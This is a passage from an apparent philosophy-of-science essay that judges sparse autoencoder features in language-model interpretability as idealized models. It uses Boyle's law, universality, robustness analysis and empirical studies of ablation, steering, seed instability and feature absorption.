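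An idealized model not only omits things but also includes a falsehood about a factor that does not matter. Under Boyle's law, for instance, the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The usual explanation treats the molecules as points that never collide and don't attract one another, although a molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second. According to Strevens, the modeller openly denies collisions that everyone knows occur in order to signal that they are irrelevant to Boyle's law. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, quotes a simpler test from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it would hardly change the predicted value.

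### Carbon dioxide at 1 bar and at 50 bar

The gas case is easy to check with numbers. Let V be the volume of one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) and let Z = PV/RT, which equals 1 for an ideal gas. The first correction for the size of the molecules and the forces between them is

Z = 1 + B/V

where B, the second virial coefficient, depends on the gas and its temperature. For carbon dioxide near 300 K it is about −0.12 litres per mole.

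At 1 bar, a mole takes up about 24.9 litres, so B/V is −0.005 and Z is 0.995. The ideal gas law is wrong by half a per cent. At 50 bar, the ideal volume is 0.5 litres, so B/V is −0.24 and the first estimate of Z is 0.76. But a gas with a lower Z is also denser, which increases the correction, and solving the equation with the corrected volume gives a Z of about 0.6. The true value is about 0.7, because the next term in the series, which this formula omits, raises Z. The real gas therefore takes up roughly 30% less room than the ideal law predicts.

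If PV is needed only to within 1%, interactions between carbon dioxide molecules make no difference up to about 2 bar, but they do at 50 bar. The assumption that the molecules don't interact is equally false at both pressures, so whether the factor it leaves out is irrelevant depends on the conditions and the accuracy required.

Testing factors one at a time can also mislead. The van der Waals equation from the previous section implies that B = b − a/RT, where b represents the molecules' size and a their attraction. With the standard constants for carbon dioxide, this gives 0.043 − 0.146, or about −0.10 litres per mole. The two effects have opposite signs, so they cancel at some temperature. For nitrogen this happens at about 50 °C, and the gas then follows the ideal law closely up to fairly high pressures. Someone who corrected only one of the two falsehoods at that temperature would make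 the prediction worse and conclude that the factor matters, even though correcting both would hardly change the prediction.

### Systems that behave alike

The models that interested the philosopher Robert Batterman don't fit Strevens's procedure well, because their parts match almost nothing in the real system. Rice, who developed the alternative with Batterman in a 2014 paper, gives the example of the lattice gas automaton, a simple model of fluid flow. Point particles on a hexagonal grid each travel in one of six directions, moving to the next node at each step. If the particles at a node have a total momentum of zero, they collide and their directions turn by 60 degrees. No fluid works like this, but with enough particles and steps the model reproduces many of the large-scale patterns of real flow.

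Batterman and Rice hold that the model explains these patterns because it belongs to the same universality class as real fluids, a set of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite differing in their parts. Physicists show this with renormalization, in which they repeatedly replace the description of a system with a coarser one that has fewer variables but the same overall form, and see which differences between systems disappear. Those differences are irrelevant to the shared behaviour. The explanation therefore comes from the model together with the mathematics that connects it to real fluids.

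D'Alessandro describes a case from climate science in a 2022 review of Rice's book *Leveraging Distortions*. Meltwater ponds on sea ice form in a way that is too complicated to simulate realistically, but they belong to a known class of systems that switch quickly between simple and intricate shapes. According to Rice, this explains why ponds of about 100 square metres, which are midway between the simple and intricate shapes, are unstable.

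A universality class would offer an attractive defence of sparse features, because the imaginary network made only of sparse features would not have to match the real one part by part, as long as both belonged to the class. Bricken and colleagues noted that similar features recur in different networks, which might suggest such a class. However, nobody has an equivalent of renormalization for language models, a calculation that would show which details of the weights don't affect overall behaviour. Another problem is that a universality class explains what many networks have in common, but an auditor may want to know whether one particular network will deceive its users, and that could depend on the details the class ignores.

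### The argument for sparse features, premise by premise

Strevens's account suits that kind of question better. Applied to sparse features, the argument would run as follows:

1. The network's output depends on its activations at a given layer, together with the later weights that process them.
2. Each activation is the sum of a few active latents, a constant offset and a residue.
3. Removing or changing certain active latents changes the behaviour to be explained.
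4. Removing the residue does not change that behaviour.

If all four hold, those latents are difference-makers for the behaviour, and a model without the residue is a minimal model of it.

The claim about the network's output follows from its design, and the claim about the sum is true of any dictionary, because the residue is by definition whatever is left over. The argument therefore depends on the two claims about removal, which need separate evidence. The claim about latents also needs strengthening, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output. An experiment has to show that changing the latent has more effect than a change of the same size in a random direction. To explain the behaviour by citing the latent's label, such as "coffee", researchers must also show that the output changes in the way the label would lead us to expect.

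Researchers test latents in two ways. Ablation sets a latent to zero, and steering adds a multiple of its direction:

ablation: x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ

steering: x′ = x + αdⱼ

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a latent is necessary on some distribution of inputs, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in some context. Both formulas leave the residue in x. Researchers who run the activation through an SAE before changing a latent often calculate the residue first and add it back afterwards, to avoid damaging the network. Because the residue is still present, a successful ablation or steering experiment is no evidence that it is irrelevant. Running the network on reconstructions alone does test this, and it made GPT-4 as poor at prediction as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the claim that the residue is irrelevant fails if the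 behaviour to be explained is prediction in general, though it may still hold for narrower behaviours.

### What ablation finds and misses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) look for the group of connected latents that causes a particular behaviour, and they use the result to repair classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues. For example, a classifier meant to sort biographies by profession might rely on words that reveal a person's gender. In their method, SHIFT, a person judges which latents in the group are irrelevant to the task, and the researchers ablate those. The classifier then generalizes better.

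This is good evidence for both the claim about latents and people's interpretations of them. Removing inert latents would have changed nothing, and someone with badly wrong interpretations would have been as likely to remove useful latents as misleading ones. But the success involved sets of latents and classification tasks, so it provides little evidence about individual latents or open-ended text.

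Ablating a single latent can easily miss a real cause. Suppose that two latents each have strength 2, and the later layers output "coffee" whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. Removing either one leaves a sum of 2, so the network still outputs "coffee", but removing both leaves 0, and the output changes. Testing the latents one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters. This is the reverse of the nitrogen case, where each factor mattered alone but the pair did not.

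*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how a language model represents its assistant persona, gives this redundancy as one of two reasons for avoiding ablation. The other is that the network reads the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one position what the researcher removed at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three latents consistent with the first reason. Suppressing any one left a small language model's writing intact on unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced it to placeholder text.

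Ablation can also exaggerate a latent's importance if it damages the network in general instead of removing one feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this in toy networks whose true features the researcher knows. It divides the drop in the target feature by the average change in all the other features, so a ratio near 1 means that the ablation affected the target about as much as it affected the others. The study also shows that a null result can mislead. In one check, steering appeared to have exactly zero effect because the latent's direction was reversed relative to the true feature, so steering pushed the output into a range that the network's final ReLU sets to zero.

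### Steering and the AxBench comparison

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with other ways of finding and controlling concepts in two of Google's language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used public SAEs for two layers of each model and took 500 concepts per layer from the latents' automatically written labels. For each concept, they assembled texts with and without it, including 144 for training.

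The detection test measures how well a method distinguishes texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Its score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the network answers ordinary instructions while the researchers push it towards the concept. Another language model gives each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

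| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent whose label gave the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

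This result suggests that SAEs are poor tools for steering, but it is less damaging to the claim that latents make a difference. Prompting can steer a model better than a latent does even if the latent has a causal role, just as asking someone to raise an arm is easier than stimulating the right nerve.

The last two rows are more troubling, because choosing the latent that best detects a concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 while steering fell slightly. A latent can therefore detect a concept very well and still do little to make the network write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains this by distinguishing input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the network reads, from output features, which have an intelligible effect on what it writes. Few latents scored highly as both, and discarding latents with little effect on the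 output made steering two to three times as good. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports, across several tasks, that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it.

Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels were part of the problem, since these often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling latents with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched tags, such as "baseball", to the latents whose activity best predicted them, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

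Jørgensen and Hansen used Arad and colleagues' filter for latents that affect the output, and were surprised that removing it worsened their results only slightly, even though the remaining criteria were purely correlational. The most likely way to reconcile this with the other findings is that the filter mainly removes latents with misleading labels, so it matters less when the labels are good. Their result makes the claim about latents considerably more credible than AxBench alone would suggest. But it applies only to the best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, and nobody knows what share of the rest would do as well.

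### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Average steering scores don't show how individual latents fail. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined such failures while checking Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. Anthropic's main demonstration used its own Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations outsiders cannot see. Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

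The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the closer a sentence came to the subject. Turning the latent up changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast staple grown in Brazil.

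Other latents had misleading labels or odd effects. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on the word "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". This latent passes the causal test, since changing it changes the output in a regular way, but its label fails because the latent seems to represent the letters "coff". A latent plausibly labelled as being about tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at low strength, and to tennis only at double that strength. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. One latent with a label about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

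Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the cases don't provide a failure rate. They do show that a latent with a sensible label may not have the expected effect. Ronge and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from Anthropic's own researchers, who found that a latent's activation predicted the effect of ablating it much less accurately than a direct estimate of its influence on the output did.

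The same steering can also have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one, according to earlier work cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that steering latents labelled as the model's disclaimers about being an AI produced a contemplative tone in one model and a habit of writing as "we" in another. They conclude that such a label describes when a latent is active, and that the latent's causal effect is a separate matter.

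### Difference to what?

Whether a latent makes a difference depends on the outcome being explained, so researchers have to choose that outcome first. Suppose a network gives "tea" a score of 3.0 and "coffee" a score of 2.5. A softmax over these two scores gives coffee a probability of 38%. If one active latent contributes 0.3 to coffee's score, removing it lowers that probability to 31%. The latent therefore makes a difference to coffee's probability but not to which word scores higher. If the scores had been 3.0 for tea and 3.2 for coffee, removing the same contribution would have made tea the higher-scoring word.

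So "this latent is a difference-maker" is an incomplete statement, just as "collisions don't matter" is incomplete without a pressure and a tolerance. Averages are especially misleading about rare behaviour. A latent that is active on one token in a million has almost no effect on a network's average performance, even if it determines what the network does on that token. Ranking latents by their average ablation effect could therefore put the one an auditor most needs near the bottom. The ranking may also change in a second training run.

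By the same reasoning, if a narrow behaviour survives when the network runs on reconstructions alone, the residue makes no difference to that behaviour on the inputs tested. This is a legitimate and useful minimalist result, but it does not show that the residue is irrelevant to other behaviours, just as the ideal gas law's success at 1 bar does not show that it will succeed at 50 bar.

### Explanation methods as idealized models

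Philosophers have had a version of this argument about an older family of explanation methods. LIME, one of the best known, explains a single decision made by a complicated model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the model classifies each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For a picture, the explanation might grey out everything except the regions that mattered. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

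Critics call LIME's explanations rationalizations. They doubt that the linear formula provides real understanding, because it calculates something quite different from the original model and sometimes gives a different output. The reply is that many scientific models share these faults and still help us understand. For example, biologists have explained why vampire bats share food using a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. On this view, LIME's departures from the truth are like scientific idealizations. They make the explanation simple enough to grasp and highlight one causal pattern among many, and the greyed-out regions work as flags in Strevens's sense.

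The reply refutes the view that a simplified model could never explain a neural network, and it applies equally well to sparse features. Each method must still make accurate predictions before we can trust it, and current explanation methods often disagree about which factors mattered.

The comparison with flags is the weakest part. A physicist who sets collisions to zero already has reason to think they don't affect Boyle's law. A dictionary leaves out whatever it didn't learn to reconstruct, whether or not it is relevant. Dropping this residue can flag it as irrelevant only after someone has tested it and found that it doesn't matter to the behaviour in question.

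### Models that do not come apart

In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) argues that trying to separate a model's true parts from its false ones is usually a mistake. He says this requires that the real system divides into relevant and irrelevant factors, that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the inaccurate parts distort only the irrelevant factors. He argues that many of the best scientific models don't meet these conditions.

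Rice's main example is an abrupt phase change, such as a liquid boiling. The standard theory assumes infinitely many particles, because for any finite number the equations give only smooth curves, with no sharp transition. This assumption misrepresents the process that produces the change, so it distorts a difference-maker, and the explanation doesn't work without the assumption. Rice calls such models holistic distortions.

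The false part of a sparse dictionary can distort the supposed difference-makers themselves, so we can't simply divide the dictionary into a true reconstruction and a residue that it ignores. In the earlier example of three directions in a triangle, when the first two features were both active at strength 1, the SAE-style reading gave each a strength of 0.5. The reconstruction was 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, so the residue was also 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂. Everything the dictionary left out belonged to the two features it had correctly found. Shrinkage has a similar effect on every active latent. In absorption, a latent stays inactive because a more specific one has replaced it in some cases, so the error even affects which latents are active.

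One reply to Rice about phase changes is that a kettle holds something like 10²⁵ molecules, and the smooth curve for that many is too steep for any instrument to distinguish from a jump. The assumption of infinitely many molecules would then be harmless by Elgin and Sober's test. Rice answers that physicists still need the infinite limit to apply renormalization, which is how they find out what is relevant.

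A second reply weakens the demand for accuracy. Rice himself notes that Weisberg's later work allows a model to distort difference-makers to some degree, and that Potochnik asks only that an explanation include every cause with a significant influence. In the triangle case, the dictionary identifies the active features correctly but gets their strength wrong by half, so under this weaker demand it could explain a behaviour that depends only on which features are present. It would fail to explain a behaviour that starts when a feature's strength passes 0.8.

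D'Alessandro is sympathetic to Rice but finds gaps in his case. Rice offers little evidence that scientists regard these models as explanatory. He also counts the lattice gas as an explanation despite its known defects, but not a comparably simple model of how cities become segregated. D'Alessandro expects the dispute over whether models can be decomposed to continue.

That dispute matters less for sparse features than one might expect, because Rice still requires an explanation to provide true information about what the phenomenon does and doesn't depend on. A dictionary could misrepresent every feature and still meet this requirement, provided that it correctly predicted how interventions would change the network's behaviour. Strevens's account leads to the same experiments. They would have to include changes to the residue, which ablation and steering leave in place.

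## Multiple models of one network

The Galilean and minimalist defences both assume that researchers will end up with one dictionary for each set of activations. Weisberg's third kind, multiple-models idealization, instead lets scientists keep several incompatible models. Interpretability researchers already have many dictionaries for the same networks, and these give conflicting accounts of what the units are. Whether the conflict is acceptable depends on what the extra dictionaries are for and what the conflict is about.

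### Why scientists keep several models

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that ecologists can't make a model general, realistic and precise at once. A complete model of an ecological community would have too many equations to solve and quantities to measure, so modellers give up one of the three goals. A fisheries biologist may give up generality and measure one population closely enough to predict its numbers. Vito Volterra gave up realism in his predator-prey equations, which apply widely and yield exact results but leave out most of what real animals do. Levins often gave up precision and asked only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

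Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, denied that the trade-off is necessary, since the three properties can't always vary independently. For instance, the van der Waals equation is both more general and more realistic than the ideal gas law, which is a special case of it. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, replied that Levins was making a practical point about what people with limited time and ability can do with complex systems. On that reading, the trade-off may disappear as methods improve.

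Weather forecasters have a different reason to keep several models. In an example Weisberg uses, the US National Weather Service combines models with incompatible assumptions because this gives better forecasts. If n models each have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If three models are each typically off by 2 °C, their average is typically off by about 1.2 °C when their errors are unrelated, and by about 1.6 °C when the correlation between errors is 0.5. At that correlation, averaging more models can't bring the typical error below 1.4 °C, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

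### Different seeds, different units

The seed is a setting that determines the random numbers from which an SAE starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. The activations came from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and each SAE had about 33,000 latents. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize the pairs' average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the dot product of the paired directions was at least 0.7 in each.

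Only 42% of the latents passed, and 30% passed in a larger dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The test is not especially strict, since a dot product of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. At least some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well.

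The amount of training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens and with 500 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with the smaller amount, but in one common design only 29% of the latents had a close match in the larger-data dictionary. For 83%, the encoder and decoder gave the same best match, but that match can be poor. In a comparison that used only 5 million tokens, the best match for a latent for medical topics was a latent for mathematical expressions and code. Good reconstruction therefore gives little reason to prefer one dictionary's units over another's.

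Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for a similar decoder direction in the other 95 dictionaries. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared types of SAE. At similar levels of sparsity, the results were:

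| Type of SAE | Average active latents | FVU | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained to work at several values of k | 64 | 0.124 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52% | 10% |

The SAE types that reconstruct better are less stable. This looks like one of Levins's trade-offs, and it may be practical rather than necessary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed about as well, but making it required training several SAEs first. Training a single TopK SAE for longer helped less, since about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

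### The same subspace cut in different ways

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same part of activation space. The triangle from the earlier example, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, can reproduce every point in its plane, and so can a second triangle with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in the first triangle is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, which gives a dot product of 0.5, so the dictionaries share no latents by the 0.7 rule.

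Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one dictionary mostly lay in a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable latents, and a subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one run also fitted those of other runs well. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread through the whole space and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

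The subspace in GPT-2 has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so finding it again is less impressive than finding a particular plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the instability of some latents may have other causes. But their result changes how to interpret the differences between seeds, since at least some of them are differences in how the dictionaries divide up a shared subspace.

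### Larger dictionaries and other designs

A remaining question is whether a large enough dictionary would yield the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. The results on seeds already count against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

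A dictionary's completeness can be tested by adding latents from a larger one and checking whether reconstruction improves. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", resembled nothing in a dictionary of 768. Adding these to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had lacked. Most of the others overlapped with latents already in the smaller dictionary, and adding them without removing their counterparts made reconstruction worse.

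Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and broke each direction down into a combination of about four of them. The combination for an Albert Einstein latent included meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

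They use an example to explain why larger dictionaries might combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, and all six directions are at right angles. A dictionary of six latents uses two to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination and use only one. If the colour and the shape each have strength 1, the sum of the latents' strengths falls from 2 to about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents even though both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

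The decomposition makes it hard to treat the latents of a large dictionary as indivisible. But the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the decomposition does not show that GPT-2 itself constructs its representation of Einstein from these parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

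*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of SAE can isolate only concepts arranged in a certain way. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from the rest. A latent in a TopK SAE is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which lets it separate concepts by angle.

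Suppose three concepts point at −40, 0 and 40 degrees in a plane, and each arrow's length varies between 0.5 and 3. No straight line separates the middle concept from the other two, because its shortest arrow ends exactly halfway between an arrow at −40 degrees and one at 40 degrees. A ReLU latent therefore can't isolate it. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can, since the direction closest in angle always has the largest dot product. But a fixed k suits only concepts that need the same number of latents, so TopK does badly when one concept occupies a single direction and another five dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can adjust the number.

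Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these weaknesses on artificial data and on activations from real networks, and designed an SAE called SpaDE that handles both arrangements. They conclude that no SAE design is best for every network. A researcher who switches designs may detect some new concepts and miss others found before, much as an ecologist makes trade-offs when switching between Levins's strategies.

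### Ten features or one curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of two descriptions of one computation. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The network receives a sequence of tokens, without an image of the page. To start a new line in the right place, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the line width and determine whether the next word will fit.

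Gurnee and colleagues first described how the network predicts line breaks with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten features track the number of characters in the line so far. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and usually two or three are active together. Other features track the width of earlier lines. Both kinds activate features that represent being near the end of the line, which combine with features for the expected next word to predict a line break.

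The second description comes from averaging the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. On this description, the count is a position along the curve. Line widths have a curve of their own, and an attention head compares the count with the width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product of the count and width vectors is then large when the line is almost full.

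Several experiments support the claim that the network uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions harmed predictions mainly where a line break came next, and replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed where the network broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that the relevant attention heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose interfered with these heads and disrupted the line break, whereas most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects.

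The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true but say that the features impose a "complexity tax", because they split one simple object into many interacting pieces. But the researchers needed the features to make the discovery. An earlier attempt without them had failed, partly because the researchers did not yet know to distinguish the current count from the line width.

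This case also limits how far the results of Leask and colleagues apply. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts into very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of a line is a natural place to begin. Some splitting still occurred, with three features covering roughly the same range of counts but responding differently to different line widths.

Later work is consistent with this. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar position features in openly available models, though automatic labels often missed their role in counting. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that, in a small network trained only to break lines, removing the counting subspace had no effect early in training but began to matter as the curve formed, which was also when the network began to break lines accurately.

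### What several models agree on

Levins proposed what is now known as robustness analysis, a way to learn from models that contradict one another. If models with different false assumptions all lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion probably does not depend on any one of those assumptions. Levins called truth "the intersection of independent lies". As an example, he used three different models to derive the conclusion that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions.

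Orzack and Sober objected that models may agree because of something they share rather than something in the world. Suppose a latent that corresponds to nothing in the network has a one in ten chance of appearing in a dictionary. If the chances are independent, it will appear in all of three dictionaries only once in a thousand cases. If an assumption shared by all three produces it, it will appear in all of them one time in ten, and training another hundred dictionaries with the same assumption will not show that it is spurious.

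Philosophers still disagree about how much robustness establishes. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends it as close to confirmation, while *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* holds that Levins never meant it to guarantee truth. Given Orzack and Sober's objection, researchers have to check what the agreeing models have in common, but the agreement still has some value.

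Different SAEs may start from the same random seed. Researchers used a public collection of SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, so the stable latents of the trained network probably reflect something it had learned. Automatic labels could still score well on the random network, so a plausible label is much weaker evidence of learned structure than recurrence across seeds. But this control can't rule out artefacts that arise when an assumption shared by all the SAEs is applied to the trained network's real structure. If the sparsity penalty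 always favours combined latents, a "blue square" latent will appear with every seed and count as stable, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

Agreement between different types of SAE is better evidence than agreement between SAEs of the same type. But ReLU and JumpReLU latents both activate when the input crosses a flat boundary, so agreement between those two types is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and TopK. All three types also reconstruct activations by adding up a few fixed directions, so their agreement can't confirm that the network builds its activations this way.

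The line-breaking study comes closer to what Levins had in mind. The curve appeared in activations averaged by character count, a method that involves no sparsity, and dictionary features learned without the counts traced the same curve. Simple classifiers trained to predict the count also had most of their variation in six dimensions. These methods are not fully independent, because they all use the same network's activations, but the interventions and the "@@" test checked the conclusion against the network's behaviour. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks character counts along a curve is therefore much better supported than a claim about any one of the ten features.

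### Choosing coordinates and disagreeing about the network

Some differences between models are harmless, like the difference between measuring temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. A formula converts one scale into the other, and every prediction stays the same. Two dictionaries also differ harmlessly if a similar translation exists between them and still works when researchers intervene on the network. The two triangles might pass this test, provided the network treats all directions in the plane alike.

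The dictionaries of coloured shapes do not pass this test. On ordinary inputs, which always have both a colour and a shape, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both reconstruct the activation perfectly. If a researcher creates an activation that contains only "blue", the six-latent dictionary still reproduces it exactly. The best combination of the nine latents leaves an error of 25% of the activation's squared length, because every latent that includes blue also includes a shape. The dictionaries also suggest different interventions, since removing "blue" leaves the square in place and removing "blue square" takes away both. Experiments on the network can determine whether its later layers read colour separately from shape.

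The ten counting features and the curve are nearly interchangeable on normal text. They could differ on unusual activations, because the features' ten separate strengths allow a combination of "about 20 characters" and "about 120 characters" that is far from the curve. If the network responded to that combination as two separate counts, that would be a reason to treat the features as separate units.

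Disagreements between explanation methods also need sorting in this way. Suppose a latent has strength 3 and raises the score for "coffee" by its strength, up to a maximum of 1. Measuring the effect of small changes shows no influence, since the score stays at 1, while ablating the latent removes the whole score. Both results are correct because the methods measure the effects of different changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar puzzle from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, so it exaggerates how much the song requires that region.

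Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to look for what stays the same as seeds and methods change. This is sound advice, but multiple-models idealization does not justify every kind of variety. In *Model Pluralism*, Veit (2020) distinguishes the modest view that different aspects of a phenomenon need different models from the stronger view, which he defends, that scientists need several models for almost any single aspect. The modest view justifies using dictionaries of different sizes and types, since each is better for some purposes. It does not justify relying on whichever seed a researcher happened to use, because seeds disagree and none has an advantage that makes up for this. Combining several seeds can be worthwhile, as it is with weather models, but a latent that appears with only one seed needs independent evidence before anyone treats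 it as a unit of the network.

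## Absorption and hedging caused by the sparsity penalty

Comparing many dictionaries can't reveal an error that training introduces every time. The sparsity penalty is a likely source of such errors because it rewards the SAE for using fewer or weaker latents. This can distort the dictionary even if the assumption that the network uses features sparsely is true, since the encoding with the lowest penalty may not match how the network built the activation.

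Absorption and hedging are more serious distortions than shrinkage, the lowering of every strength by λ/2 described earlier. The pressure towards sparsity causes absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers. In hedging, one latent mixes the directions of several features. This comes from minimizing reconstruction error with too few latents, so a sparsity limit can cause hedging but isn't necessary for it.

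### Why a general latent goes silent

Suppose a network has a feature p for words that start with S and a feature c for the word "short". Both are vectors of length one, at right angles to each other. Since "short" always starts with S, c never occurs without p, and the activation for "short" is p + c.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for p and one for c. An alternative keeps the first latent but points the second along (p + c)/√2, which also has length one.

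| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the S latent on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of the "short" latent on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

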